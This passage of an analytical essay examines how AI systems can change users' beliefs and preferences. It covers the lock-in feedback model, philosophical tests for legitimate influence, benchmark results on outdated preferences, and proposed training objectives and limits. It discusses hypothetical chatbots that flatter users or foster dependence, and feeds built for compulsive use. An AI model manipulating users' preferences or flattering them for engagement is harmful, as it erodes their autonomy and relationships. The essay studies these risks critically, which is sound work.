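In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that a loop of this kind could cause lock-in across a whole population, with some beliefs becoming dominant and staying so despite contrary evidence. Language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to millions of users and then learn from what those users say next.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and $N-1$ users are all trying to estimate the same unknown number, such as the average effect of a medicine. Everyone makes a noisy observation at each step. Users also hear the AI's current estimate, and the AI hears theirs, but users don't talk to each other. If $q$ is how confident someone is and $p$ is the part of that confidence that comes from their own observations, then

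$$q^{\text{user}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2\, q^{\text{AI}}_t, \qquad q^{\text{AI}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_1 (N-1)\, q^{\text{user}}_t.$$

Users mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, when it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs. The confidence they take from the AI returns to them every two steps, multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Here $\lambda_1$ is how much weight the AI gives each user and $\lambda_2$ is how much users trust the AI. A value of 1 for either means as much as one's own view. Qiu and colleagues prove that users eventually reach the truth if $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is at most 1, and almost certainly never do if it is larger.

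Suppose there are 100 users and both trust weights are 0.11. The number of users times the two weights is then 1.21, and borrowed confidence grows about 14,000-fold in 100 steps, while the evidence from a user's own observations grows only a hundredfold. New observations soon count for almost nothing, and any error in the early estimates becomes permanent. If both weights are 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the borrowed confidence fades.

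The threshold is so low partly because the AI adds up its users' confidence as though each were an independent witness. With a million users, almost any trust would be enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues reply that people trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If developers reduced the weight on each user so that all users together counted as one person, lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves.

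The same arithmetic applies to one user with a personal chatbot. The product is then $\lambda_1\lambda_2$, so the danger arises only if the user or the chatbot gives the other's view more weight than its own. A chatbot that flatters its user may do that, which makes the mathematics a rough model of *folie à deux*. Personalising chatbots would therefore replace one large loop with many small ones, without necessarily removing the danger.

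The model also leaves out forces that work against lock-in. Qiu and colleagues mention human fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion. An AI that learns mathematics from a proof checker, for example, gets information that its users' beliefs can't distort. Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm also improved people's judgements. The proof also assumes a true answer exists. Questions of value may have none, so the proof can't show that a population will settle on the wrong values.

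To see whether the process works in ordinary language, the researchers simulated 100 people and one trusted authority with GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people began with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The authority read all their opinions and gave them a summary, and they revised their views. After 200 rounds, opinions on one question had almost converged. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, which had no information except the group's opinions. Real users have other sources and can stop trusting a chatbot that makes mistakes.

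The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new GPT versions were released, and stayed lower. They would expect this if each version had learned its users' earlier beliefs and repeated them back. In some cases, though, variety rose, perhaps because people had found more uses for the chatbot.

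The variety of users' messages could drop on a release date for other reasons. A better model may attract different users, or existing users may start bringing it tasks, such as programming, that involve a narrower set of concepts. Variety is also a poor measure of what people believe. A company could test the hypothesis more directly by giving a new version to a random half of its users, surveying both halves on the same questions for several months, and then showing everyone good evidence against the most popular answers. If the hypothesis is right, users of the new version should agree with each other more and be harder to persuade.

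## When a change in what someone wants is acceptable

Teachers, friends and novelists all change what people want, and people are often grateful to them. A rule against all such influence would forbid teaching, so anyone who wants to limit how AI systems change people's preferences has to distinguish acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

Three invented people show how hard this is. Maya, who is fourteen, found mathematics dull until an AI tutor gave her puzzles she could just about solve, and a year later she does mathematics for pleasure. Tom's video feed has given him a craving for clips at midnight, which he regrets every morning. Joan used to look forward to seeing her friends. Since she began talking to a companion chatbot every evening, she has stopped wanting to see them, and she says she is perfectly content. (Joan's change is larger than any in the companion experiments, where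 a month with a warm chatbot only slightly raised people's interest in AI company.)

Most philosophers who write about when a change in what someone wants is acceptable look at how the change came about, or at what the person thinks of it. Judging the wants themselves, such as by calling mathematics good for people and midnight scrolling bad, requires somebody to decide which wants are good, and the change may alter the person's own answer. A year ago, for example, Maya would have called an evening of algebra a waste.

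### The fox and the grapes

A hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), the social theorist Jon Elster uses this fable against utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. On their view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people unconsciously adjust their wants to fit their options.

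Joan may be in the fox's position. If she lost interest in her friends after they became busy and hard to reach, her contentment is poor evidence that she has lost nothing.

Some people adapt to their limits and seem no worse off. A dancer with a ruined knee might deliberately train herself to love choreography. Elster approves of this and calls it character planning, but he has trouble saying how it differs from what the fox does. The fox's change was unconscious, but Colburn (2011) points out in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that people also come to want food or sleep unconsciously. Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. The fox presumably still likes ripe grapes in general and has turned against only the ones he can't reach. That may be right about the fox, but Joan has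 had a year to bring the rest of her views into line, and she might now think friendship in general is overrated.

Elster also suggests that blind drives shape the fox's preferences, while the dancer's follow from a preference about what to want. This is his most promising suggestion, and it depends on an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

### Wanting to want

Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. According to the university notes *Frankfurt's Theory*, he thought every person has such volitions, whereas a "wanton" does not care which desire moves him to act. An unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing his desire to stop were stronger.

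Tom is an unwilling addict on a small scale. The feed fails by his own standard, so nobody else has to decide whether the videos are bad for him, which is an advantage of Frankfurt's approach. Maya is glad to be someone who loves mathematics, so her tutor passes. But Joan's companion passes too, because Joan likes being someone who needs little company.

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman found a counterexample, which Colburn discusses, to the view that higher-order wishes have authority. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient desires. On that view, she should suppress her reluctance. Friedman thinks the reluctance may be more truly hers, since her upbringing produced the wish to obey.

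Asking people later whether they are glad they changed runs into the same difficulty. Suppose half the changes a product causes are good, by whatever standard is correct. If the product leaves people's judgement alone, perhaps 90 per cent of those with a good change later approve of it, and 20 per cent of those with a bad one. One person's approval then raises the chance that her change was good from 50 to 82 per cent. But suppose the product also alters people's ideas about how to live, so that 95 per cent approve of a good change and 90 per cent approve of a bad one. Approval then raises the chance only to 51 per cent, so it is almost no evidence that the change was good, even though nearly everybody approves.

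Maya's tutor also helped produce her approval of mathematics, so her approval is weak evidence in the tutor's favour, but it isn't evidence against the tutor.

Colburn thinks autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live by that decision. They must endorse their values, or be disposed to endorse them if they reflected. In reply to Friedman's problem, he adds that their reflection must be free of covert influence. An influence is covert if it explains someone's preference only as long as she doesn't know about it. For example, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience wants ice cream in the interval. Someone who learns of the trick either finds a reason of her own for wanting ice cream or is left with a craving she disowns. Likewise, the fox couldn't go on sincerely calling the grapes sour if he knew he was doing it because they were out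 of reach.

A practical test of this would be to tell people how a change came about and see whether they keep the preference for reasons of their own. Maya could read all the tutor's instructions and still enjoy a proof. Joan might reconsider if she learned that the company had trained her companion to prolong subscriptions, or she might say she had always assumed so. Colburn need not approve even then, because he claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence. But he doesn't say what else would be wrong with her case.

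### Changes that nobody can judge beforehand

Consent beforehand often isn't available, though it might seem safer than approval afterwards. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why. Paul imagines someone with a chance to become a vampire, whose vampire friends all say they love it. To choose rationally, she would compare how good each life would be for her. But she can't know what being a vampire is like until she is one, and by then she will care about different things. Paul's everyday example is having a child. Similarly, Maya could not have given informed consent at thirteen to loving mathematics.

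One objection is that other people's experience counts as evidence, since someone can learn how parents like her usually fare without knowing what parenthood feels like. Such evidence is more useful when outsiders can observe the results, such as parents' health or sleep, than when it consists only of converts being glad, because a vampire's enthusiasm may just be an effect of becoming a vampire. Paul advises choosing according to whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. That could help a prospective parent, but it is a poor standard for the makers of a feed, because Tom opened the app out of curiosity and that doesn't make his craving acceptable.

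In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a more gradual process, in which a learner acts on an inkling of a value she can't yet fully see. After a few puzzles, Maya suspects there is something valuable in mathematics and works to find out what it is. Tom never watched midnight clips in the hope of learning to appreciate them. But Callard's account doesn't cover the moment the tutor first caught Maya's interest, because Maya had no inkling then.

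### Steering one's own change

Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) argues that people's values can be changed, that only some changes are legitimate, and that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy here depends on how a change happens, not on whether its result is good, just as a properly elected government is legitimate even if it passes a bad law. To assess legitimacy, Ammann asks how far people determine the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening.

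Ammann's examples are about jazz. One man suspects he is missing something and goes to concerts until he loves the music. A woman comes to love it after joining a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to convert its members. They end up with the same taste, so the objection to the cult must concern its methods. Another listener becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender keeps serving videos about it. Ammann finds this neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The listener didn't seek the change, the company had commercial motives, and the feed may encourage compulsive use, but nobody coerced anyone. If the app did change Ruth's taste between January and April, her case is unclear in the same way.

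Ammann's account works for the start of Maya's interest, because she could have put the first puzzle down. Tom, by contrast, tries to stop and can't. Joan can delete her companion at any time, but her friends may no longer call, so returning to her earlier life has become harder even though the app doesn't prevent her from leaving. This explains why her case is troubling even if her contentment is real.

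Some good changes, however, are hard to interrupt. A patient might enter a strict treatment programme because she can't walk out on the second day. Ammann accepts that requiring legitimacy will sometimes rule out a change people would have welcomed, but thinks dropping the requirement would be riskier. One could also count the patient's decision to enter as steering, if she knew the terms and the programme ends.

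The duty not to prevent legitimate change matters for assistants that remember their users. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) asked 160 people to rate their preferences before and after new experiences they had planned. After 17.5 per cent of these events, between two and five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The researchers then wrote six-month chat histories for simulated users whose preferences changed in similar ways, and asked 25 models which of five replies suited the user's current preferences. The best model was right 52.8 per cent of the time, and all 25 chose the reply that matched the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points. An assistant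 that keeps acting on a user's old preferences might make them harder to leave behind, though Li and colleagues tested only the models' answers and not their effect on anyone.

### Values off the rack

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a fault that can arise even when people consent. In value capture, a person with rich or still-forming values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and lets that version dominate her decisions unaltered (Nguyen, *Value Capture*, 2024). While promoting *The Score*, a new book on the subject, Nguyen said more briefly that "the simplified version takes over" (Daily Nous, *Value Capture in Philosophy*, 2026).

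Nguyen tells of a couple who refused to go to the opera on holiday because it would not add enough steps on their fitness trackers. A better-documented example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. American law schools used to have different missions, so applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Once a magazine began ranking the schools, most applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school they could get into.

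Nguyen objects to adopting values that people can't adjust to fit themselves. People improve their values by trying them out, noticing whether they feel absorbed or bored, and adjusting. Nguyen was miserable trying to climb harder and harder rock faces, and flourished after switching to elegant climbs. Nobody can tailor a step count like this, because an institution designed it to mean the same thing for everyone. By contrast, the friend who introduced Nguyen to jazz would have been disappointed if, ten years later, Nguyen still valued exactly the same things as she did.

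By this standard, Maya's tutor would be at fault if she came to care only about its points. Value capture is little help in judging Tom's or Joan's case, though, because neither of them is chasing a score.

A surgeon who adopts a hospital's hand-washing target exactly as given seems to be a counterexample to Nguyen's view, since tailoring the target to her personality would be dangerous. Nguyen can reply that capture is a trade-off and not always wrong. Another possible reply is that someone who regularly checks a target against her fuller values isn't captured. The surgeon cares about her patients and would drop the target if it harmed them.

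Value capture can also happen to groups, sometimes while they still describe their values in the same words. For example, a video company may say it wants contented viewers but judge every version of its feed by minutes watched. Value capture may therefore explain the behavior of the company behind Tom's feed better than it explains Tom's own.

### Eight objectives for an AI system

Engineers need a criterion they can put into a training objective. Carroll and colleagues compared eight candidates in their 2024 paper, using the dynamic-reward model, in which a system's actions can change the preferences used to evaluate those actions. Their comparison relies mainly on two examples.

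Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth 100. Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, but he would hate it if he became one.

| Objective | Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Converting Bob pays off by the third step |
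| Final | Those she has at the end | Converting Bob pays off at once, and his earlier objections don't count |
| Initial | Those she had at the start | The system makes Derek a poet and keeps him one; if Bob began as a conspiracy theorist, it would undo his recovery |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | It can still push Derek into poetry, and it gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
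| Constrained real-time | Current ones, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic | Current ones, for the next step only | It permits clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person, as with Derek |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set she could come to have | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

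Maya's case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, because she would dislike the first lesson and love the later ones. Carroll and colleagues themselves note that retelling an example with a different story can change which outcome seems right, even though every number stays the same. A formula based only on how much each self likes each outcome leaves out how the change happened, which is what Colburn and Ammann care about.

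The last objective in the table is the strictest. It requires that a system's way of acting, $\pi$, be at least as good as doing nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, by every set of preferences $\theta$ that the person could come to have:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

$EU_\theta$ is the total value the person can expect, judged by $\theta$. If the system does nothing, the two sides are equal, so doing nothing always passes, and the system does nothing if no other policy passes. Suppose a year of lessons is worth −20 by Maya's present preferences and 300 by the ones she would develop, while having no lessons is worth 0 by both. The lessons fail because they are worse than no lessons by her present preferences. If several policies pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve by one set of possible preferences without making it worse by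 another.

Inaction passes the test because the test compares it with itself. Kanwal and Tran say it passes because it leaves preferences unchanged, but that isn't quite right, since in this model Maya's preferences may change without the system. Inaction would pass even for a patient whose addiction gets worse while the system does nothing, so passing doesn't show that inaction is harmless.

### Constructive alignment

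Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence is unavoidable and often good. They propose constructive alignment, in which a system improves people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity (the kind of person someone thinks she is) and values. Three of their limits apply directly to the cases here.

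- *Inner conflict.* The system may cause only so much disagreement between the layers, added up over time. Tom's feed would fail, because his midnight wants oppose his idea of himself.
- *Later regret.* At the end, the person must not strongly wish that things had gone differently. Tom's feed fails again. Joan's companion passes, for the reason that makes later approval unreliable.
- *Size and speed of change.* The person's preferences may not move too far, or too fast, from where they would have been under some baseline.

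They also want systems to avoid worsening the factual errors that people's preferences depend on, and to keep people's options open when those preferences are unclear.

The limit on size and speed is the one that could catch Joan's companion. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the distance, at time $t$, between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran require

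$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all } t.$$

Both conditions have faults that look fixable. The second is described as a limit on speed, but $\Delta(t)$ is the whole gap at time $t$, not its growth since the last step. With a limit of 3, a gap of 3 that opened overnight would pass, while a gap of 4 that took ten years to open would fail. Capping $\Delta(t)-\Delta(t-1)$ instead would limit speed. The first condition counts a lasting change again at every step. A gap of 2 that lasts fifty weeks uses up 100 of the budget $B$, so a lifelong love of mathematics would be among the changes that use up the most.

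Choosing the baseline is harder. Suppose Joan's wish to see her friends is 8 out of 10 without a companion, 4 with a typical rival product and 3 with her own companion. Maya's interest in mathematics is 2 without a tutor and 8 with either a good human tutor or her AI one. Suppose also that the largest permitted gap is 2. Measured against life without the product, the gaps are 5 and 6, so both products fail. Measured against the usual alternative, the gaps are 1 and 0, so both pass. To allow the tutor and stop the companion, someone would have to compare Maya's tutor with a human tutor but Joan's companion with no companion. They would probably do so because they believe that learning mathematics is good for people and losing interest in friends is not, which is the kind of judgement the formula seemed to make unnecessary.

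Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they leave the baseline unspecified. For education, they suggest a human tutor as the comparison. They add that a baseline of no intervention is wrong when someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

### Who should choose the baseline

If nobody else chooses the baseline, the company will, and it has an interest in the result. It could compare each version of the companion with the previous one. Joan's wish to see her friends could then fall by one point with every release, from 8 to 2 over six releases, without any release exceeding a two-point limit on change.

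The case for leaving the choice to users is that they live with the result and want different things. Maya may want a tutor that tries to win her over, while a classmate just wants to pass the exam. If each says so at the start, nobody has to decide what a good life is for both of them. Letting users choose also gives them some of the steering that Ammann asks for. But after months of use, the product may already have changed the preferences a user bases her choice on, so she needs to choose early and to see her earlier answers whenever she reconsiders.

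Even then, her choices may conflict. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Respecting Alice's choice doesn't settle which request to follow. A delay might help. The assistant could tighten a limit as soon as she asks, but wait a day or a week before loosening it.

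Public rules are better suited to problems that individual users can't manage. Children can't sensibly choose their own baseline, and Joan's friends, who have lost her company, have no say in her settings. A regulator can also stop companies from picking a flattering comparison and require them to let outsiders measure the change. But a government that chose the baseline for citizens' political opinions would gain the influence that the rule was meant to limit. It would be safer for the law to specify who measures the change, when users choose a baseline and how they can change their minds, and to fix the baseline only in narrow cases such as products for children.

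Britain already combines the two approaches for online gambling. Gamblers can bar themselves from every licensed site for six months, a year or five years, and can't cancel before the period ends. Gamblers decide whether to be protected from their own later choices, and the law makes companies respect the decision. The scheme is fairly easy to enforce because a site can check whether someone on the list has tried to log in. A rule about Joan's companion would first require a reliable way to measure how much she wants to see her friends.
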